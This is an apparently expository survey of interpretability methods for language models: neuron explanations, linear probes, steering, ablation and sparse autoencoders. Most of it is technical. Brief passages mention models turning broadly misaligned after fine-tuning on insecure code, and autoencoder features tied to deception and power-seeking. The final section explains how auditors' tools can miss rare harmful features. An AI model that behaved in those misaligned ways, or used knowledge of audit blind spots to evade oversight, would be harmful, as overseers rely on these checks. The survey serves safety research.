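*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) was the largest early attempt to label neurons. GPT-4 was given texts with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. It then predicted the activations from the explanation alone, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. The researchers did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them (1.7%). OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reported that just over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8 and that most of those neurons were not very interesting.

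A low score doesn't prove that a neuron is polysemantic, because GPT-4 gave worse explanations than people did, and a neuron might represent a single concept that people have no word for. High scores were not very reliable either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons responded to all and only the texts that fitted their explanations, and whether changing a neuron affected how the model handled the concept. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

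People can also find a pattern that doesn't correspond to any feature in the network. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the ten sentences that most activated a given neuron in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, while those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates. The top sentences from novels showed a third pattern.

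The researchers repeated this for 25 neurons and 33 random directions, and added 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences as a control. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets, 82% of the random-direction sets and 14% of the control sets. Across the four text collections, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

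Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences in its representation space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will resemble one another. Each text collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster furthest along a given direction differs between collections. Annotators also sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

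The result is stronger evidence about the method than about neurons. The "neurons" here are coordinates of BERT's output vector, with no activation function applied to each one separately, so there was little reason to expect them to be more meaningful than other directions. But the test would have made a researcher confident in both the neurons and the other directions.

Sharing also makes the strongest activations a poor sample of what a neuron responds to. In the example above, the polysemantic neuron computes 0.89x₂ + 0.73x₃ + 0.52x₄ before squaring. Suppose all three features have the same range of values and only one is active at a time. Any value above 82% of the neuron's maximum must then come from feature 2. A researcher who looked only at those inputs would call the neuron a detector for feature 2, although features 3 and 4 account for half of its variance.

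*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found a similar difference in a trained language model. It compared neurons with the units of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a layer using a few active units at a time. A judge tried to distinguish the texts that activated one unit from those that activated another. On the strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as transcoder units. When the texts came from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the transcoder units' scores. A neuron's weaker activations formed several coherent clusters.

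*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested how well automatically generated descriptions of neurons predict which texts activate them, using 100 neurons per model. The descriptions scored between 0.565 and 0.667 for ordinary models, where chance is 0.5, and 0.866 for a model that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer. The ordinary model that scored 0.667 was as wide as the sparse one, so most of the improvement came from the sparse activations rather than from more neurons.

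Neurons can be useful for analysis even when their labels are poor. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state a city is in. Small sets of neurons represented single steps, such as going from the city to the state, and changing them changed the answer. A neuron can play a clear part in one task even if it responds to other features elsewhere, because most of those features are absent from that task's inputs.

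### What a probe's score means

A layer can store a feature even when a linear probe for it scores poorly, as with the opposite pairs described earlier. When the two features in a pair have frequencies of 20% and 1%, the probe explains only 6% of the rarer feature's variance, but the ReLU readout explains 80%.

Whether a layer seems to contain a feature also depends on how the probe is scored. A probe that classifies inputs by whether h is below −½ is linear apart from its threshold. It detects the rare feature on 80% of the inputs where it appears, with no false positives. The layer therefore seems to contain the feature if the probe only has to detect it, but not if the probe has to predict its value. Shi and colleagues advise stating the kind of decoder, the permitted error and the distribution of features along with any claim that a feature is or isn't readable.

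A probe can also succeed when the layer doesn't store the feature at all. Suppose the dropped feature in the five-feature example had a correlation of 0.7 with the most important feature and none with the others. With the same weights, a linear probe would explain 49% of its variance by reading the most important feature instead. It would score almost as well as a probe for the second feature, which does have half a dimension. Testing the probe on inputs where the dropped feature and the most important feature are uncorrelated would show that it isn't reading the dropped feature.

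A probe can detect a feature that the network does not use. Shi and colleagues note that many properties of the input can be read linearly from a randomly initialised network, before training has given the network any use for them. They sort claims about features into six levels, from the claim that a feature is present in the activations to the claim that it explains the network's computation. A probe can support only the lowest two, presence and accessibility. Showing that the network uses a feature requires changing the feature and measuring the effect.

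Such tests often show a smaller effect than the probe suggests. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons in the Pythia models that detect French text. Removing one raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model may have other neurons that do the same job, so a neuron's ability to detect French is weak evidence that the model depends on that neuron.

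Shi and colleagues also describe a 2026 report by Gurnee and others that split a language model's concept vectors into two parts. One part combined directions to which the model's output is sensitive, and it held about 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping this part between two concepts brought the second concept into the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. A probe fitted to the whole vector could therefore get most of its signal from the part that hardly affected the answer. The experiments used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication, so these percentages may not apply to other models.

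### The width needed to read many features

The limits on linear probes are stricter when one set has to read every feature at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* considers a layer where at most E of N features are active, with values between −1 and 1, and every readout must be within ε of the correct value. The number of dimensions the layer needs then grows nearly with the square of E.

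Part of the reason is simple. Each active feature adds interference to a readout, and in the worst case all E contributions have the same sign. To keep the total below ε, each overlap must be below ε/E. Random directions achieve this in about 4 ln N/(ε/E)² dimensions, by the estimate given earlier for nearly perpendicular directions, so

m ≈ 4E² ln N/ε²

is enough. With a million features and an allowed error of 0.5, this is about 22,000 dimensions for ten active features and about 550,000 for fifty.

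Proving that no better design exists is harder, because probe vectors can differ from representation vectors and avoid some of their overlaps. The proof considers the table of dot products between every probe vector and every representation vector. For accurate readouts, the entries on the diagonal must be close to 1. A table built from vectors with only m coordinates has rank at most m, and a low-rank table with ones on its diagonal must have some large entries elsewhere. The same is true of the table for any large subset of the features, so large entries are common and some probe must have many of them. At least half of these have the same sign, so an input that activates those features together produces a large error. The resulting lower bound is proportional to

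(E²/log E) · log(N/E)

The bound also covers on/off features that a linear classifier only has to detect, so adding a bias and an activation function to the probe doesn't greatly increase the number of features it can read. This is consistent with the ReLU's success with opposite pairs, which was an average over inputs in which the two features were rarely active together. The bound requires the probes to work for every combination of up to E features.

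A decoder that adapts to each input needs far fewer dimensions. Basis pursuit, a standard method from signal processing, finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values that would produce the observed h. If the feature directions are suitable, it recovers any combination of E features exactly from a number of dimensions proportional to E log(N/E).

Vompa's earlier estimate, for linear readouts that need to work only with high probability for any one set of active features, lies between these results. Its width is proportional to E. For a million features, the three requirements compare as follows:

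| Decoder | Inputs it must handle | Width grows with | Increase in width from 10 to 50 active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | every combination | E² log N | 25 times |
| Linear | any one combination, with high probability | E log N | 5 times |
| Basis pursuit | every combination | E log(N/E) | about 4.3 times |

Because of this gap, a layer can contain features that no set of linear probes reads reliably. The network may not be able to use these features either, because a single layer applies weighted sums and a simple activation function, so it faces roughly the same limit as the probes. Vompa points out that transformers can in principle decode iteratively over several layers, which would let them use features that linear probes miss. It is unknown whether trained models do this.

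### Pushing along one direction

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the network runs, usually to strengthen a feature or behaviour. If we push with strength a along the direction of feature i, the activations become

h′ = h + a wᵢ

and the readout of any feature j along its own direction changes by

wⱼ · h′ − wⱼ · h = a (wᵢ · wⱼ)

Steering along feature i also changes the readout of every feature that overlaps with it. In the pentagon arrangement of five features, adding a steering vector of length 1 along one feature raises that feature's readout by 1 and those of its two neighbours by 0.31, and lowers the other two by 0.81.

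To compare the intended effect with the rest, square the changes and add them up. The target's share of the total is

‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² = Cᵢ

which is capacity again. In the five-feature example, the share of the push that reaches its target is 100%, 50%, 33% and 17% for the four stored features. A different steering direction can do better in a layer that isn't saturated, but its share can't exceed the leverage score. The features that are hardest to read linearly are therefore also the hardest to steer cleanly, as long as later layers read each feature along its own direction.

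A ReLU with a negative bias hides small side effects but not large ones. Suppose the pentagon's readouts have a bias of −0.31 and no feature is active. Steering along one feature's direction with strength 1 leaves both neighbours' readouts at zero, while strength 3 raises them to 0.62. This is one reason to expect side effects to grow as steering gets stronger.

Ablation, which removes a feature instead of adding one, has a similar problem. The usual method deletes the component of h along the feature's direction. For directions of length 1, this multiplies the part of feature j's readout that comes from feature j itself by

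1 − (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Ablating feature 1 in the pentagon leaves 90% of the signal for each neighbour but only 35% for each of the other two features. These losses occur even when feature 1 is absent. In an opposite pair, ablating either feature deletes both. A drop in performance after ablation therefore doesn't show that the network was using the ablated feature.

Steering has side effects in trained language models. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered models often lost track of the user's question and had an average coherence score of 49.3, compared with about 88 for models prompted to show the same behaviour. Steering worked about as well as prompting, or better, for personality traits, but much worse for imitating public figures, which requires specific knowledge. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared several steering methods on two models and found that the intended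 effect and the side effects generally increased together. No method had a stronger intended effect than prompting without also causing more side effects.

Some methods do less harm. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. In most of the models tested, accuracy on standard benchmarks held up at every angle. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, whose performance fell at angles between 160 and 280 degrees. The paper attributes this drop to interference from other features in the chosen plane and describes smaller models as more susceptible to it, but does not test this explanation separately.

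Overlap is only one possible cause of side effects. Strong steering can move activations outside the range that occurred in training, which may make the output incoherent regardless of which features overlap. Some behaviours are also related in meaning, so making a model more cheerful should make it less gloomy even if no unrelated features share dimensions. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how steering each of about 50 behaviours changes every other behaviour in three open models. The resulting table resembles WᵀW, but its entries can reflect related meanings as well as overlapping directions. *Probing the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Polysemantic Interventions* (Gong, Lai and Song, 2025) gives more direct evidence of overlap. In two small models, steering along a feature unrelated in meaning to a target still shifted the output toward the target,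 and the shift was larger when the two directions overlapped more.

Fine-tuning can have similar side effects, because training that strengthens one feature also strengthens features with overlapping directions. Shi and colleagues report that Minegishi and others (2026) used this to explain why training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly elsewhere. In Gemma-2 2B, they removed the half of the training examples that lay closest to features for toxic content. The number of misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57, which was a larger drop than when they removed the same number of examples at random. Filtering with a language model that judged the examples' content worked about as well, so the experiment supports the role of overlap but doesn't show that measuring overlap is a better way to filter than judging content.

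## Recovering shared features with sparse autoencoders

A linear probe can only find a feature that someone has already named, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features without naming them first. A sparse autoencoder learns a set of directions that can rebuild many activation vectors, using only a few directions for each. If every activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions, the learned directions may be those feature directions.

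An autoencoder turns the m activations of a layer into a much longer list of entries and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

z = ReLU(Uh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c

Each column of D is a direction of length 1, and the entry zⱼ is how much of direction j goes into the reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active entries, so that most entries are zero on any given input. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use one entry for the positive side of each neuron and one for the negative side. It would then rebuild every activation perfectly, but its entries would only repeat the neurons' values.

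Newer designs replace the penalty with other controls. TopK keeps only the K largest entries on each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more entries than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry. Matryoshka autoencoders also require the first part of the list to rebuild the activations by itself, which encourages general features to appear there. The lists are long, with 73,728 entries for a 2,304-dimensional layer of Gemma-2-2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026).

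### When the directions are the network's own

Shi and colleagues list five assumptions behind sparse autoencoders. Features must lie along straight directions, each must need only one dimension, and only a few may be active at once. They must also be present in the layer under study, not spread over several layers, and the data must determine their directions uniquely. The circular features for weekdays and months break the second assumption because a circle needs two dimensions. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) adds that each autoencoder design makes its own assumptions, so no single design is best for every layer. TopK, for example, suits features that differ in angle and have the same number of dimensions.

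*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the last assumption precise. An autoencoder is identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to give approximately the same directions and entries, apart from their order and sign. Identifiability is necessary for the directions to be the network's own, but it isn't sufficient, because every run could give the same wrong directions. Basis pursuit can decode many features from a narrow layer because it is given their directions, whereas an autoencoder also has to learn them.

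A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without learning the features that produced them. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. The autoencoders had 4,096 dictionary entries. Matching pursuit autoencoders, which pick one entry at a time and subtract its contribution before picking the next, reconstructed the activations best, but their directions matched the true features poorly. When the researchers used fewer dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, the reconstruction improved and the match got worse.

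The Matryoshka design reconstructed poorly but was the best at detecting features, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels scored 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features. Linear probes could therefore read out information that the autoencoders failed to isolate.

### What an entry for a rare feature is worth

Suppose a feature is active with probability p and then adds a vector of length a to the activations. Suppose also that this vector is perpendicular to everything the autoencoder already rebuilds. Without an entry for the feature, the average error is pa². With an entry of size z, the error and penalty together are

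p[(a − z)² + λz]

which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. (The penalty therefore makes the autoencoder underestimate active features, which some newer designs correct.) The entry lowers the loss by

p(a − λ/2)²

The list has a fixed length, so features compete for entries, and rare features are at a disadvantage. A feature active on one token in 10,000 lowers the loss only a hundredth as much as an equally strong feature active on one token in 100. If the list had unlimited entries, any feature with *a* greater than λ/2 would be worth including, however rare, because rarity reduces the benefit and the penalty by the same factor.

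An extra dictionary entry can also reduce error more by splitting a common feature into variants than by representing a rare one. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of tokens and has two variants, whose vectors lie 0.3 to either side of their average. If we ignore the penalty, giving each variant its own entry, instead of one for both, removes an error of 0.01 × 0.3² = 0.0009. A first entry for a feature of length 1 that is active on one token in 10,000 removes only 0.0001.

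The toy models allocate dimensions by a similar rule when all features have equal weight, since dropping a feature increases the loss by its frequency times its average squared value. Rare features can therefore be at a disadvantage both when the network allocates its dimensions and when the autoencoder allocates its entries. If the network has dropped a feature, a is zero and the autoencoder has nothing to recover.

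The network's loss depends on how much a feature improves its predictions, whereas the autoencoder's loss depends only on how far the feature moves the activations. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and others (2024) in which an ordinary autoencoder used 593 entries for a cluster around one direction with high variance. Changing the activations along that direction hardly affected the model's output after the first token. An autoencoder trained to preserve both the model's output and its later activations used two entries.

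### Which features autoencoders find

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders of three sizes, with up to 34 million entries, on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. To test which concepts the autoencoders covered, they gave the model a concept such as the physicist Richard Feynman, took the five most active entries, generated a description of each and had a person judge whether it matched the concept. They were less likely to find an entry for a concept the rarer it was in the training data, and larger autoencoders covered rarer concepts.

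Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. The model may store some of the others mainly in other layers, or as combinations of more general features.

Larger lists also produce more matches by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that even an untrained autoencoder matched labelled image concepts better as its list grew from 128 to 4,096 entries. A gain in coverage from a longer list is therefore convincing only if it exceeds the gain an untrained autoencoder gets from a list of the same length.

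Artificial data avoids this uncertainty because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 features in random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 entries. They counted a feature as recovered if some entry's direction had a cosine of at least 0.8 with it. In the more realistic version, the features' frequencies ranged from about 0.0003% to 6.3%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

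The objective does little to help recover the rarer features because they account for so little of the activity. The most frequent 8% of the features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most frequent 43% account for nearly 99%. An autoencoder that found only those 43% would miss more than half the features but only slightly more than 1% of the activity.

Even when all 3,200 features were equally common, each active on 0.6% of inputs, BatchTopK recovered only three of them, while TopK recovered 99.9%. BatchTopK still explained about 67% of the variance. The test may be unusually hard, since it had 20 active features in 100 dimensions, which is more crowded than the 160 active entries in 2,304 dimensions that the researchers used for Gemma. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly found, through theory and experiments, that autoencoders generally fail to recover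 all the features unless very few are active at once.

A strong activation can make up for a feature's rarity, as the factor (a − λ/2)² suggests, so features that are both rare and weak are the least likely to be recovered. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) points out that BatchTopK tends to select rare features with large values over weaker features.

Changing the training method may help. The method in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) sets target frequencies for groups of entries, reserving some for rare features. It recovered nearly all of 4,096 features in 128 dimensions. However, each sample had only three active features, and all 4,096 were equally common, so this test doesn't show that the method finds features much rarer than the others.

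Entries for rare patterns are also less reproducible. Shi and colleagues report that Gerasimov and others (2026) compared separate training runs on the same activations. The entries that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others responded mainly to rare surface patterns in the text, although together they occupied similar subspaces in each run.

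### Splitting, absorption and merging

An autoencoder can also give a feature an entry and still misrepresent it. In splitting, for example, several entries divide one feature among them. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and others (2025) in which the data were two round clusters in 100 dimensions and so had only two features. A list of 1,000 randomly constructed entries had a lower combined error and penalty than the best list of two. An autoencoder can therefore split a feature even when the feature has no finer structure.

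Absorption happens when a specific entry replaces a general one on some inputs. Suppose feature 1 is "the word starts with S" and feature 2 is "the word is *short*", with perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂ of length 1. Feature 2 is active only when feature 1 is. If each feature has its own entry, the word *short* activates both entries, and the total sparsity penalty is 2λ. If the second entry's direction instead points along w₁ + w₂, that entry can reconstruct the activation alone with a value of 1.41, and the penalty is 1.41λ. The reconstruction is just as good, but the entry for S-words no longer activates on *short*.

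Chanin and others (2025) found this in Gemma-2-2B. One entry detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but did not activate on *short*. Another entry, specific to that word, supplied the missing information, and removing it sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. Someone reading only the general entry's strongest examples would not notice that it misses *short*. The Matryoshka design reduced the measured absorption rate on this kind of task from 0.49 to 0.05, but it explained two percentage points less variance.

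Merging, also called hedging, occurs when a list is too short and one entry covers several correlated features. If the autoencoder has a single entry for two equally common features that are positively correlated, pointing it halfway between their directions leaves less error than pointing it along one of them. A network can gain from storing correlated features in one direction for the same reason. If the network has merged them, a merged entry describes the network correctly, even if it doesn't match a human list of concepts.

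In the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, stronger correlations between features raised the explained variance and slightly lowered the F1 scores, as expected if features merge. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, looked for the point at which recovery gives way to merging, but found neither recovery nor merging in 200 training runs. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the typical learned direction had a cosine of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the closest true feature, and about ten times too many entries were active. The runs covered ten of the 165 planned settings. They suggest that what training finds may not be predictable from the best possible solution of the objective.

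### Variance left unexplained

Autoencoders also leave some of the activations out. According to Shi and colleagues, a 2025 study by Engels and others fitted the unexplained share of the variance in one layer of Gemma 2 9B as

0.186 + 2.708 M^(−0.317)

where M is the number of entries. The formula gives about 31% for 16,000 entries and 22% for a million. No list, however long, would bring it below 18.6%, but that limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes they measured.

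The part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder misses could contain rare features, features that are active too often for a sparse list, curved features or errors from training. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that it also contains interactions between features, which would mean that activations are not simple sums of features. Claflin trained a second model to predict an autoencoder's error from its active entries, and this reduced the error by about 23%. But 95.5% of the correction came from the second model's linear part, so most of the gain doesn't require interactions, and a larger autoencoder might have achieved much of it.

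### Directions close to their random start

Because the true features of a language model are unknown, researchers judge autoencoders by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether these scores depend on learning the right directions. They trained three restricted versions of each autoencoder. One fixed the directions in D at random values, another fixed the encoder weights, and the third let each direction move but kept its cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

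For BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active entries, the results were:

| Version | Variance explained | Concept detection, one entry | Concept detection, five entries | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

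The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts stay the same. In another test, a language model described each entry and then predicted where that entry would be active. The version near its random start scored 0.88 on this test, and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

These results show that a high score on such tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's features. Full training still helped, as no single restricted version matched it on every measure. Across the layers and models tested, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for concept detection with one entry, and in 20 of 30 for editing.

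A cosine of 0.8 also leaves a direction more freedom than it may seem to. The direction can keep that cosine with its random start and still have a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that start. That is similar to the imperfect matches that ordinary autoencoders reached in Plascencia's tests. But when Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.3 with such a feature, concept detection fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

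Randomising the language model gives similar reason for caution. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, found that autoencoders produced similarly interpretable entries for transformers with trained weights and with random weights. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), advises against two measures in the most widely used test suite for autoencoders. On one of them, 11 of 35 trained autoencoders scored better than a list of the true directions with exactly correct values.

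### Where recovered features helped

Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not rejecting the method. Shi and colleagues describe several tests in which learning clearly matters, and the method's defenders can cite these.

Karvonen and others (2024) trained autoencoders on a model that predicts chess moves, where the state of the board is known. They scored how well the best entry detected each board property. The average was 0.48 for the trained model and 0.11 for a model with random weights, so the autoencoders found real information about the board. They also missed much of it, since linear probes scored 0.98. Makelov and others found that fixed random directions did much worse than trained ones in a language task that required changing a few entries to produce a specific change in the output.

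Marks and others (2025) used an autoencoder to repair a classifier that predicted people's professions from text. In its training data, gender perfectly predicted profession. In Pythia-70M, they identified 67 autoencoder entries that affected the classifier. A person read them and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, this raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 24% to 76%, whereas removing 55 random entries changed nothing. In Gemma-2-2B, the same procedure raised that accuracy from 18% to 50%. The person needed to understand the entries well enough to tell gender from profession, but did not need a balanced dataset.

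Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared the coordinates of a Gemma-2-2B layer with the 16,000 entries of a sparse autoencoder. For each of four news topics, they took the 50 most active coordinates and the 50 most active entries. About 30% of these coordinates were common to all four topics, but only about 10% of the entries were. Reducing the activity linked to one topic also disturbed the other topics less when they did it through entries rather than coordinates. Their finer measure of separation is less convincing, because it gives a perfect score to any unit active for only one topic, which favours units that are rarely active.

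When researchers already know which concept they want, simpler methods usually work better than sparse autoencoders. Shi and colleagues report that ordinary probes detected named concepts better on average than probes built on autoencoder entries, even when examples were scarce or one class was rare. In one comparison of steering methods, autoencoder entries scored 0.17 out of 2 and prompting scored 0.89, although choosing the entries more carefully later narrowed the gap. The strongest case for using autoencoders is therefore to discover features that nobody has named in advance.

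### Rare features that matter to an auditor

Someone auditing a model for dangerous behaviour may care most about a feature that hardly affects the autoencoder's training loss. Suppose a feature leads to harmful behaviour but is active on only one token in ten million. It would appear about 50 times in the 500 million tokens that Korznikov and colleagues used to train each autoencoder. An entry for it would lower the loss by 1/100,000 as much as an entry for an equally strong feature active on 1% of tokens.

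The evidence for this concern is indirect. In toy models, rare features get less of the space or none of it, and autoencoders recover frequent features more often than rare ones. Features tied to harmful behaviour in a real model may also hold little capacity, but this is an inference, and no one has measured it. It may not be true of all of them, because harmful behaviour may use common features in an unusual combination, and later training can make a feature common or give it a large effect on the loss.

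Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet found features related to deception, power-seeking and vulnerabilities in code, and changing some of them altered the model's output as expected. Autoencoders can therefore recover some features that matter to an auditor. But these examples were selected successes, and the researchers thought they had found only a tiny fraction of the model's features, so an auditor can't infer from the examples how many similar features the autoencoders missed.

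A feature with low capacity may still have a strong effect on behaviour. If a network's later layers read a rare harmful feature through a ReLU, as in the opposite pairs, the feature could affect the network's behaviour fairly reliably even if an auditor's linear probe barely detected it.

An auditor can partly correct for rarity by choosing different data for the autoencoder. Raising a feature's frequency from one token in ten million to one in a thousand makes an entry for it 10,000 times as valuable. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applies this general principle by training specialised autoencoders for rare concepts in a particular domain. Makelov and others found that autoencoders trained on text for one task came close to a list of directions built from labels. Those trained on general text did worse on every test, though the researchers had tuned them less. But choosing such data requires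 some idea of what to look for. It also doesn't change how the network allocates its dimensions, so it cannot recover a feature that the layer under study doesn't store.
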